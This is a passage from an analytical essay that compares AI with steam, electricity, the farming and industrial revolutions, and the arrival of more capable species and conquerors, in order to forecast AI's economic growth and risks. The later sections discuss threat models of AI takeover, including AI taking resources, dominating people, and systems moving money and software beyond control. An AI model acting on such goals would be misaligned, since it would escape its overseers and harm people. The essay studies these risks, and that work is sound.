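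Alexander responds to the self-driving car example by noting that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. If software takes decades, he argues, that shows how much data current software needs, and a better design might need less. He agrees that AI's role in research will grow gradually, but says gradual growth can still be very fast, just as Mount Everest is steep without any sudden jumps in height.

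Narayanan and Kapoor responded in the guide that their view does not depend on whether AI can improve itself, because the external barriers would remain even if it could. They also thought the field was far from achieving self-improvement. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI learned to improve itself.

How well their answer works depends on the barrier. A trial that measures whether cancer patients survive for five years takes at least five years, however clever the researchers are. Governments can keep licensing rules and liability laws in place, though they may come under pressure to relax them. A shortage of people who know how to reorganise a firm is a weaker barrier, because an AI that could manage firms would relieve it. David's factory owners had to wait for engineers to learn how to design electric factories, which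 advanced AI would speed up, and for old buildings to wear out, which it might not.

External barriers seem weakest in AI research itself, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast in autumn 2026 is early evidence for Alexander's side. But AI research could still run into other limits. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes a July 2026 report arguing that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results might slow millions of automated researchers.

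### Where both sides think the comparison ends

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until there is "strong AGI", which they defined roughly as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything those people can do, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, AI will not be normal at all, and the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

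Both sides accept the comparison with electricity for AI that still needs people, but doubt it for a system that can take over each new task as soon as the old one is automated. They disagree about when and how such a system will arrive. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI could come only from long experience in the real world, which would limit how fast it develops, and they say their framework might remain useful if progress is that gradual.

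All five thought that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That expectation now looks too cautious, because a year after the statement Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematician guided the work. The proof doesn't refute the prediction of slow effects, which is about what happens after a capability exists.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

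Surveys of American firms give very different levels of AI use, mainly because their questions and samples differ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share was 17.3% at first and 24.6% eleven months later. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American businesses would be using AI by late 2029.

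Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged six rounds of the survey and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI by October 2026, up from around 30% in February. This series may be hard to extend because an executive order has made the Bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its questions.

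Other sources give higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September 2026. That figure apparently comes from the records of Ramp, a corporate card company whose customers are not a random sample of businesses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI.

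Use has been light, though. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over three years. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported no effect on employment, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This resembles early electric factories, which used new motors to turn their old shafts.

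Habits may be changing faster than those surveys suggest. Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with real use, but near-daily use is the kind of evidence they ask for. If it keeps growing at a similar rate, people are forming new habits faster than they did with computers, and at least one of the barriers Narayanan and Kapoor describe is lower.

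### Cost

AI is also becoming cheaper much faster than the earlier technologies did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of steam power took about forty years to fall by somewhat more than half.

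The price of achieving a given test score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye caution that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. One reader pointed out that finished work also involves failed attempts, checking and a person to approve the result, and that these costs probably fall much more slowly. Another asked how much of the decline came from investors subsidising AI companies.

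Cheap AI removes one cause of the earlier delays. A mill owner in 1800 had good reason to keep the water wheel because steam cost more. A manager in 2026 can usually afford to try AI, so if its effects are still slow to appear, the price of the model is probably not the reason.

### Productivity

Output per hour in American non-farm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. This was revised up from the estimate in the bureau's November release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. *Productivity and Costs* puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.3% a year, well above the 1.5% of the previous twelve years but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but single quarters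 are erratic, and it would take several more like it to show that the trend had changed.

AI could already be raising productivity without showing up clearly in the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI had raised labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, based on how Americans used it in August 2024. Spread over the two years since the first popular products, that is 0.06 to 0.44 percentage points a year. The top of this range is slightly more than steam added in its best decades, but it would be easy to miss in figures that the Bureau has just revised by 0.3 points. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a point a year.

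The prediction of slow effects has held up so far. But this is weak evidence against Alexander and his colleagues, who also expect AI to spread fairly gradually until it approaches strong AGI. If both views make ordinary productivity growth in 2026 about equally likely, seeing it is little reason to prefer either. The speed of AI research inside the leading companies is a better test, since only Alexander's side expects it to accelerate dramatically within a few years.

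### Slow does not mean safe

The history of general-purpose technologies is much more informative about speed than about harm or benefit. A technology could meet all three of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's criteria, by being in every office, improving each year and inspiring thousands of inventions, while making most people's lives worse. Steam, electricity and computing did coincide with large gains in health and income, but they are only three cases from one connected history, and people directed all of them.

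Productivity figures are also inconclusive, because they measure output and not who receives it. British output per worker grew faster than wages for decades after 1780.

Slow adoption gives governments time to respond to harms that grow with use, such as job losses, but it offers less protection against harms that need only one user. A hospital network has to train staff, satisfy regulators and replace old software before its patients benefit from AI, but a criminal gang can skip most of that. With nuclear fission, for example, the first bombs came within seven years of its discovery, but nuclear power didn't supply a tenth of the world's electricity until the 1980s.

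Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that attackers face barriers too. They argue that the best defences against misuse are often outside the AI model, such as email filters that block fraudulent messages no matter who or what wrote them. This is convincing for familiar crimes, where defenders have had years of practice, but less so for a new kind of attack that does most of its damage the first time.

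They themselves don't treat slow adoption as proof of safety. They say in the guide that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. In the joint statement with *AI 2027*, they agreed that training AI to behave as people intend is an unsolved problem, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly having the wrong aims, a precaution that steam engines never required.

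## What do the farming and industrial revolutions predict about growth?

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric motors, cars and computers all arrived during that time, and none of them raised the rate for long. But the growth rate of world output rose from around 0.3% a year in 1400 to 3% in 1900, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI. If AI could change the growth rate of the whole economy, the right comparison may be with earlier changes of that size, the beginnings of farming and industry.

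### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson made a forecast from this class of events years before he argued with Yudkowsky about method. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides the past into *growth modes*, long periods in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady rate.

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back to 2 million BC, most of them compiled by the economic historian Brad De Long. Nobody measured output for nearly all of that time, so De Long inferred it from population estimates. He assumed that people before industry lived near subsistence, so twice as many people produced about twice as much. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted population estimates based on genetics. He then looked for the combination of steadily growing curves that best matched the series, and preferred one with three.

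| Growth mode | Doubling time of world output | Became the largest part | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

The last date looks odd because industry takes over from farming very gradually in this fit. Farming replaced hunting much more abruptly, perhaps because the two competed for the same land and labour.

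Hanson predicted the next growth mode by assuming that it would speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one had. The industrial economy doubled every 6.3 years, 144 times as fast as the farming economy, and another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to about 2.3 weeks. Using the speedup from hunting to farming instead gives 1.3 weeks. Hanson got a third figure, 2.1 weeks, by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier mode. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would be several million times larger after a year.

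The three figures agree closely, but they rest on two economic transitions and one biological trend. They also depend on how Hanson combined the curves. When he added four curves together instead, the fit was nearly as good, but the next doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. Nobody has ever seen the world economy double in 6.3 years. When Hanson wrote, he estimated the actual doubling time at about 15 years, and the same arithmetic with 15 years gives a next doubling time of three months. His preferred fit implies that world growth should have reached about 5.5% a year by 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates. Output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year.

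Hanson's dates are less reliable still. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson tested the method by refitting the curves using only data up to 1900. The four-curve version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. The actual figure was 37-fold. That is a fair result, but industry was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show that a forecaster in 1700, with only one economic transition to go on, could have foreseen the second.

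### Continuous acceleration

Other researchers see no separate modes, only growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger. They describe it with the equation

*g* = *s* · *y*^*B*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is the size of the economy, *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly size affects growth. If *B* is 0, size makes no difference and growth is exponential, like money in a savings account at fixed interest. If *B* is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does.

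If *B* is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before. When *B* is 1, for example, each takes half as long. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, infinitely many doublings would then take only twice as long as the first. The time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(*B* × *g*).

| *B* | Growth rate after output doubles, starting at 3% | Time until infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | Never |
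| 0.55 | 4.4% | About 61 years |
| 1 | 6% | About 33 years |

Infinite output is impossible, so the equation must fail at some point. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

The economist David Roodman made the most careful version of this model in a 2020 essay and paper for Open Philanthropy. His data series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people producing $400 each, and ends in 2019. He estimated *B* at about 0.55. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a war could affect all later output, and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In half of the simulations starting from 2019, output became infinite by 2047.

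Roodman reads that date as a sign of instability rather than a literal forecast. He thinks an economy whose growth rises with its size could collapse as well as boom. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated boom turned into a crash.

Roodman also checked his model against history. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, only about 5% of simulations produced as much output as the world had in 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also higher than in at least 90% of simulations, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the earlier surge. Industrial growth therefore looks more like a break than a smooth curve, which favours Hanson. Since 1990, growth has been slower than Roodman's model predicts. A curve with a *B* of 0.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, nearly twice the real rate. When Davidson adjusted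 the model to start from the actual growth rate, the predicted explosion came about 40 years later.

### How good are the ancient figures?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), by Ben Garfinkel, tests the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He concluded that a single jump in growth around the industrial revolution explained the evidence at least as well as Kremer's claim. Even if the population figures were sound, they could not rule out plain exponential growth, because fitting the growth equation to the figures up to 1700 gave a range for *B* of about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

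Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether *B* was 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0, since any positive value leads to an explosion. He accepted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and that all of them may be in the past. But he didn't think this made the future calmer. If Hanson's next growth mode doubled output every few weeks, the mode after that could arrive within days.

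Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the comments on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better. Garfinkel replied that those later centuries could be one slow transition, and that some of the population growth came from potatoes and maize brought by ship from the Americas, a gain that could happen only once.

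One piece of evidence doesn't depend on the world totals. Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their ranking by population at that date exactly matched their ranking by technology in 1500. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. Independent trials like these are rare in the history of technology, and they support the idea that more people produce more inventions. But the region with the most people, Eurasia and Africa, also had the most animals and crops that could be domesticated, so population may not be the whole reason.

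Garfinkel is right that the ancient figures are too unreliable to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps. Either way, they show that growth was far slower in 1000 BC than in 1950. This is a reason not to assume that today's growth rate is permanent, but it doesn't support predictions as specific as a date of 2047 or a doubling time of 2.3 weeks.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

Roodman gives an example of how growth can lead to faster growth. An economy starts with one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output in a generation. For every unit of output, people add one unit to each input, so the next generation has two of everything. Twice as many workers with twice the equipment and skills produce twice as much, and doubling the technology doubles that again, so output is 4. Each input then rises by 4 to 6, and output is 6 × 6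 = 36. Output has grown fourfold and then ninefold. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would only have doubled each generation.

Technology is the deciding factor in growth because any number of people can use the same idea. A second factory needs its own machines, but nobody has to invent them again.

For most of history, people were part of this loop. Better crops fed more people, and more people had more ideas. But from about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output made people richer but not more numerous. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Davidson thinks this change broke the loop and explains why economic growth stopped accelerating in the richest countries after about 1900 and worldwide after about 1960.

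Growth might also have stopped accelerating because new ideas became harder to find. Davidson found that, in several standard models, growth would have kept accelerating despite this if population had kept rising with output. He therefore thinks birth rates mattered more, though he is not certain. The models he trusts most also imply that growth will slow this century unless AI prevents it, because the number of researchers can't keep rising quickly when populations don't. If so, the steady 2% growth that most forecasters extend into the future depended on a rapid rise in the number of researchers that is now ending.

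### Could AI restart the loop?

A company that wants more human researchers has to compete for a limited number of people. If AI systems could do the research, the company could buy more chips and run more copies. Extra output would pay for more copies, which would produce more ideas and so raise output again. Davidson therefore says that in one sense "this time will be the same", because AI would bring back the condition under which growth accelerated before 1880.

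He defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, which doubles output every 2.6 years. He put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time to cause explosive growth this century at over 30%, and the chance that it would then do so at over a third. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of more than 10%, and elsewhere in the report he puts it at about 30%. He wrote before ChatGPT, and 30% now looks low for the arrival of such AI by 2100. If its arrival were nearly certain, the chance of explosive growth would be more than a third by his reasoning.

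Many economists object that no large economy has grown by close to 30% a year. China grew by about 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Davidson replies that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the historical maximum as a limit, though it doesn't show that growth will speed up again.

A more specific objection is that explosive growth should appear in some part of the economy first, as it did in British manufacturing. The economist William Nordhaus ran seven tests for signs of this in American data. Five suggested that the economy was not moving towards explosive growth, and the other two suggested that it would arrive around 2100. Davidson took these results as evidence against explosive growth before 2040, but weaker evidence against it in later decades, because Nordhaus's data ended in 2014 and covered information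 technology as a whole, of which machine learning was a tiny part.

He was least sure about physical and political limits. Mines and power stations take years to build, some experiments can't be hurried, governments may restrict AI, and people need time to adjust. He thought it less than 50% likely that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, because every country would have a strong incentive to remove it. However, he said he had spent little time on the question.

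### Weak links

Economists have since worked on the bottlenecks in more detail. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, so the slowest one limits the rest. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, *a* and *b*, and output is

1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*).

If people do one unit each of tasks *a* and *b*, output is 1. If a machine then does ten units of *a* while people do one of *b*, output rises only to 1.8. Even an infinite amount of *a* would bring it only to 2. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so on this formula an unlimited supply of it would make the country only 2% richer. Growth continued at about 2% after 1970, even though, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out, someone who knew then that computing would become 100 million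 times cheaper might have expected an unrecognisable economy.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that productivity growth in American businesses since 1950 would have been 87% lower if no more tasks had been automated after that year. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The estimate relies on an unusual measure of automation, since they asked ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when. They also projected two futures. If automation continues as it has across private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite in about 2060, when the last tasks holding back output have been automated.

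Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports that Jones and Tonetti's faster projection puts growth at 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come sooner than they assume. The disagreement is about the speed of automation, which the formula can't predict.

Weak links may also allow more growth than the software example suggests. If machines could do unlimited amounts of the work that now makes up 90% of output, then under the same formula output could rise tenfold before the remaining tenth stopped it. It could rise further if displaced workers moved into that tenth. A tenfold rise takes almost nine years at 30% growth a year. So weak links might not prevent a growth explosion, though they would eventually end one that left some tasks to people.

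Harm can also come sooner than growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, while a person can damage the chain by breaking just one.

### The loop inside AI research

The newest models represent the feedback between research and output in more detail. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, describe two loops. In one, better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and in the other, higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other work led to infinite growth within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks if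 automation of the remaining tasks advanced quickly enough.

Part of the second loop is already running. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the loop can work inside a single firm, where better AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing, so it could speed up AI without yet affecting the national economy much. Ordinary growth figures in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that the loop is absent.

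Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. These odds are for progress in AI, not national output.

The odds that software progress will accelerate depend on how much harder research is becoming. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains the usual test. Automated research should accelerate if doubling research effort has more than doubled the quality of algorithms, and slow down if it has less than doubled it. But the test leaves out the difficulty of dividing the work among millions of AI researchers.

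### What economists expect

Most economists don't expect anything close to explosive growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was American growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 1.7% to 2% in most official and private projections.

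The economists also forecast growth under rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. They gave this scenario a 14% chance. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth was 3.5%, a rate the United States last sustained for a decade between 1992 and 2001. They saw an 80% chance that growth in 2050 would be between 1% and 7%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement among experts came mainly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

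Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, quotes the economists' reasons. Many cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and some said that no developed economy had sustained growth above 10%. Others mentioned ageing populations, wars and the time needed to build power stations. The forecasts are therefore partly based on the outside view from general-purpose technologies, so they can't independently confirm it. Still, the economists had read a description of AI far more capable than today's and knew the arguments about bottlenecks. A forecaster who expects 30% growth should be able to say which of those bottlenecks the economists are wrong about.

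### A break or more of the same?

The two reference classes come from the same history but lead to opposite forecasts. Steam, electricity and computers suggest that AI will take decades to add a percentage point or so to growth, while the farming and industrial revolutions suggest that the growth rate could multiply. A forecaster who chooses between the classes by asking whether AI is "more like" electricity or farming has mostly assumed the answer.

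Steam added little to British growth for more than fifty years, yet it was part of the largest break in growth since farming began. Slow adoption of AI in the 2020s would therefore be compatible with a later break. In Hanson's illustration, a new growth mode raises the growth rate by only 6%, for example from 3% to about 3.2%, in the first year anyone notices it. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

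The two classes of past cases differ in whether people remain an essential input that spending can't increase. People remained essential in the age of steam and electricity, so growth settled at a steady rate once birth rates fell. If AI and robots could replace people in nearly all research and production, that limit on growth would disappear. Neither set of past cases shows whether they can.

Faster growth in output would also not show who gained from it. For the period before industry, the output series is little more than population multiplied by a subsistence income. Farming made output grow 246 times as fast by adding more farmers, who in many regions were shorter than the hunters before them. In the economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress, the richest tenth of Americans hold 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share they last held in 1939. Roodman suggests that if AI systems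 kept the accounts a century from now, they might include the welfare of artificial minds, which could far outnumber people. World output could then keep doubling, as it did under farming, without making any human better off.

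## What do cases of a more capable agent arriving predict?

Unlike steam engines and electric motors, advanced AI might have plans of its own, since companies already sell AI agents that pursue a goal over many steps. Some people think its arrival will be more like that of a new species than a new machine. *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) sets out the argument that people dominate other animals mainly because they think and cooperate better, so an AI that did both better than people would come to dominate people. It quotes Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who wrote in 2017 that if two species both want to be dominant, "they are going to have conflict".

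People have also encountered agents more capable than themselves, such as foreign armies, governments and large companies. In 2023 the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used several such comparisons in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* to estimate the risk from AI more capable than people.

### Humans among other species

Between about 38,000 and 2,000 BC, as people spread around the world, half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals, such as mammoths and giant kangaroos) died out. The losses were heaviest where people arrived suddenly. The Americas and Australia lost 62 to 80% of their megafauna, while Eurasia and Africa, where the animals had evolved alongside people, lost 11 to 26%. Researchers have argued over how much a changing climate contributed, but Freitas-Groff accepts the common view that people were the main cause.

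Smaller animals have done better. Under 2% of mammal species have died out since 1500, although a projection that Freitas-Groff uses has 16% disappearing within a century. Many of the survivors have little room left. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the weight of all mammals, as the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?*

People usually wiped out these animals in the course of getting meat or farmland, rather than because they wanted to exterminate them. Many people who worry about AI similarly expect it to use land, energy and materials for its own purposes, without regard for anyone living there. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, because the survival of gorillas now depends on humans, a close relative that is more intelligent than they are.

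However, humans are creating AI, whereas mammoths did not create the hunters. Humans could test several kinds of AI and keep the friendliest, or agree to stop making more. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

A commenter on *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested that other human species, such as the Neanderthals, were a closer match because they needed much the same food and territory as *Homo sapiens*. Freitas-Groff had already looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 such species (roughly 6%) had died out because of *Homo sapiens*. But he considered the figure too uncertain to use, because climate may explain most of the losses and some groups interbred with *Homo sapiens*.

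### Stronger societies meeting weaker ones

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took the capital of an empire of several million people. Tens of thousands of local soldiers who wanted to be rid of the Aztecs fought on his side, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. Over the following century about 90% of the people in the Americas died, mostly of disease. According to the historian Daniel Headrick, Europeans occupied or controlled 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914.

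The weaker societies did not all suffer the same fate.

- **Tasmania** had several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants when the British settled there in 1803. By 1847 only 47 people remained in the camp where the government held the survivors, though Aboriginal Tasmanians have many descendants today.
- **The Māori** of New Zealand acquired muskets and signed a treaty with Britain. Their numbers still fell from around 100,000 in 1769 to 42,000 in 1896, but have since grown to nearly a million.
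- **India** lost its independence but not its population. Around 1900 about 1,000 senior officials, nearly all of them British, governed almost 300 million people.
- **Japan** signed unequal treaties after American warships arrived in 1853, then copied Western industry and defeated Russia in 1905.

Cortés's allies show how a divided society can lose to a few newcomers. Tlaxcala had good reasons to accept Spanish help against an old enemy, and it could not have known that Spain would later rule both. Governments and companies that hand power to AI to get ahead of their rivals could make the same mistake.

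Conquest is a poor match for AI in other respects. Most of the deaths in the Americas came from germs that the Europeans did not know they carried, and AI has no obvious equivalent. The conquerors were also people, who learned local languages, married into local families and sometimes campaigned against their own side's cruelty. They usually wanted workers, too, whereas advanced AI might not need anyone. The Spanish, for example, treated the miners of Peru appallingly but needed their labor.

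Freitas-Groff left conquest out of his estimates. He considered using a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear, but decided that this mostly reflects people being absorbed into larger societies, which is not like extinction. That is reasonable for estimating extinction, but he also estimated how much control people might lose. Conquest would have given a high figure for loss of control, since most of the societies Europeans tried to conquer lost their independence for a time.

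### States and companies

Governments and large companies are more capable than the people in them, in the sense that they can do things no individual can. They also control a great deal. In Freitas-Groff's data, government spending equals 44% of American output, governments employ 18% of workers in rich countries, and companies hold more than half of the world's assets.

Such powerful organisations have both harmed and helped individuals. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments killed about 170 million people outside battle between 1900 and 1987, though many historians think his figure is too high. Over the same period, governments built sewers and ran vaccination campaigns, and life expectancy roughly doubled.

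AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, uses companies to challenge one of the main arguments that AI is dangerous. The argument says that highly competent AI systems with bad goals will gain the power to achieve those goals, so the future will go badly for people. The same reasoning seems to apply to companies, so anyone who accepts it has to explain why companies have not destroyed humanity.

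The usual explanation is that any company, including the East India Company, has staff who can refuse its orders, customers who can leave and courts it must answer to. A company also can't make a thousand copies of its best engineer. This answers the challenge, but it also implies that AI would be about as manageable as a company as long as it depended on human staff, customers and courts. That description fits an AI agent working for a firm under ordinary law fairly well, but not a system that runs its own firm and can move its money and software to another country within minutes.

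The figures for states and companies are also hard to interpret because, as Freitas-Groff acknowledges, nobody can cleanly separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to its members. For example, when a government collects a tax and pays it out as a pension, the pensioner decides how to spend it. One of his measures is the share of people who are citizens of some state, which is 99.9%, but being a citizen of Denmark doesn't put someone almost entirely under Denmark's control.

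### From history to probabilities

Freitas-Groff estimated both the chance that AI causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to people that AI will control. For each reference class, he collected several measures, converted them to periods of ten and fifty years, and averaged them, giving more weight to those he found more relevant.

For the species class, for example, he began with the 50% of megafauna species that died out after people arrived. But people are only one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as he could tell the other seven have caused no extinctions. If the reference class is the arrival of any great ape, the average loss per arrival is 50% divided by eight, or 6.25%. If it is the arrival of any of the roughly 450 primate species, the average is 0.11%. He used all three figures. He also included mammals that people had brought to islands,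 where each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points and new plant-eaters had no effect.

He then considered how fast AI would act. People took tens of thousands of years to have these effects, so an AI that acted at the same speed would have almost no effect in fifty years. An AI that did as much computation in those fifty years as humanity has done in its history might have the full effect. When estimating control of resources, he gave these two possibilities equal weight, which halved the average for states and companies from 40% to 20%.

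The table gives his results for the first fifty years after such AI arrives.

| Reference class | Chance of human extinction | Average | Share that AI controls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | Almost 0 to 50% | 6% |
| Threatening or major inventions | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.9% | 1.25% to 17.8% | 13.7% |
| Known extinction risks | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | – | – |
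| AI systems so far | 0 to 0.104% | 0.07% | 34% to 69% | 30.5% |
| Defects in products | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | – | – |
| States and companies | – | – | 4.7% to 50% | 20% |

The 67% is the share of megafauna genera, or groups of related species, that died out. The estimates for threatening inventions use the Jeffreys prior, with between seven and 81 past cases. Known extinction risks include asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. The highest figure for known extinction risks comes from a chance of about 1 in 90,000 a year that a bioterrorist attack kills everyone.

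Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. He put AI's share of control over resources at 5% to 60%. People and their organisations have taken over a large part of the world's resources without wiping out most other species, so it makes sense that control came out so much higher than extinction, though this surprised him. Control is also not necessarily bad, since the total would include an AI that ran a hospital well on its owners' instructions.

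### How much depends on judgement

Freitas-Groff calls the study rough, says he was at times "a bit fast and loose" with the model, and asks readers not to treat the results as final. He had to decide which inventions would have looked threatening at the time, which animals count as intelligent, and how much weight to give each class. He gave the most weight to species, then to known extinction risks, and much less to the rest. He thought the data on AI systems so far provided little evidence about extinction, since at most a few dozen incidents had involved AI systems killing people and none of the curves he tried fit the data on deaths.

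The result depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 50% and 0.5% is about 25%, but the geometric mean of their odds, which Freitas-Groff also reports, is about 7%. For the share of resources that a more capable species takes over, the ordinary average is 6% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.014%, less than 1/400 as large. At least one of his averages looks wrong, because he reports 30.5% for AI's future share of the economy, although the lowest estimate he gives for it is 34%.

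The risk also depends on whether AI arrives once or many times. If each advanced system independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a hundred of them would bring the chance of at least one catastrophe to nearly 10%. Freitas-Groff found that counting every AI company, patent or publication as a separate source of danger raised his estimate by a factor of ten to a hundred.

The choice of reference class matters more than any of these other choices. The average for species is about 1,200 times the average for known extinction risks, though both classes are plausible and rest on real data. Freitas-Groff accepts Yudkowsky's complaint that people can keep countering one reference class with another, but thinks comparing them still shows which ones a given answer depends on. He thinks only the megafauna support a chance of extinction near or above one half. Someone who puts the risk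 that high therefore needs to explain why people are like mammoths, just as someone who puts it at 1 in 10,000 needs to explain why AI is like a known extinction risk such as an asteroid.

### Will AI be more like a wolf or a dog?

The main objection to the species comparison is that people design, train and select AI, whereas natural selection shaped animals to compete. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that machines would therefore have no drive to dominate. *Instrumental succession*, a 2026 paper, similarly traces human goals to reproduction, which engineers don't have to build into an AI.

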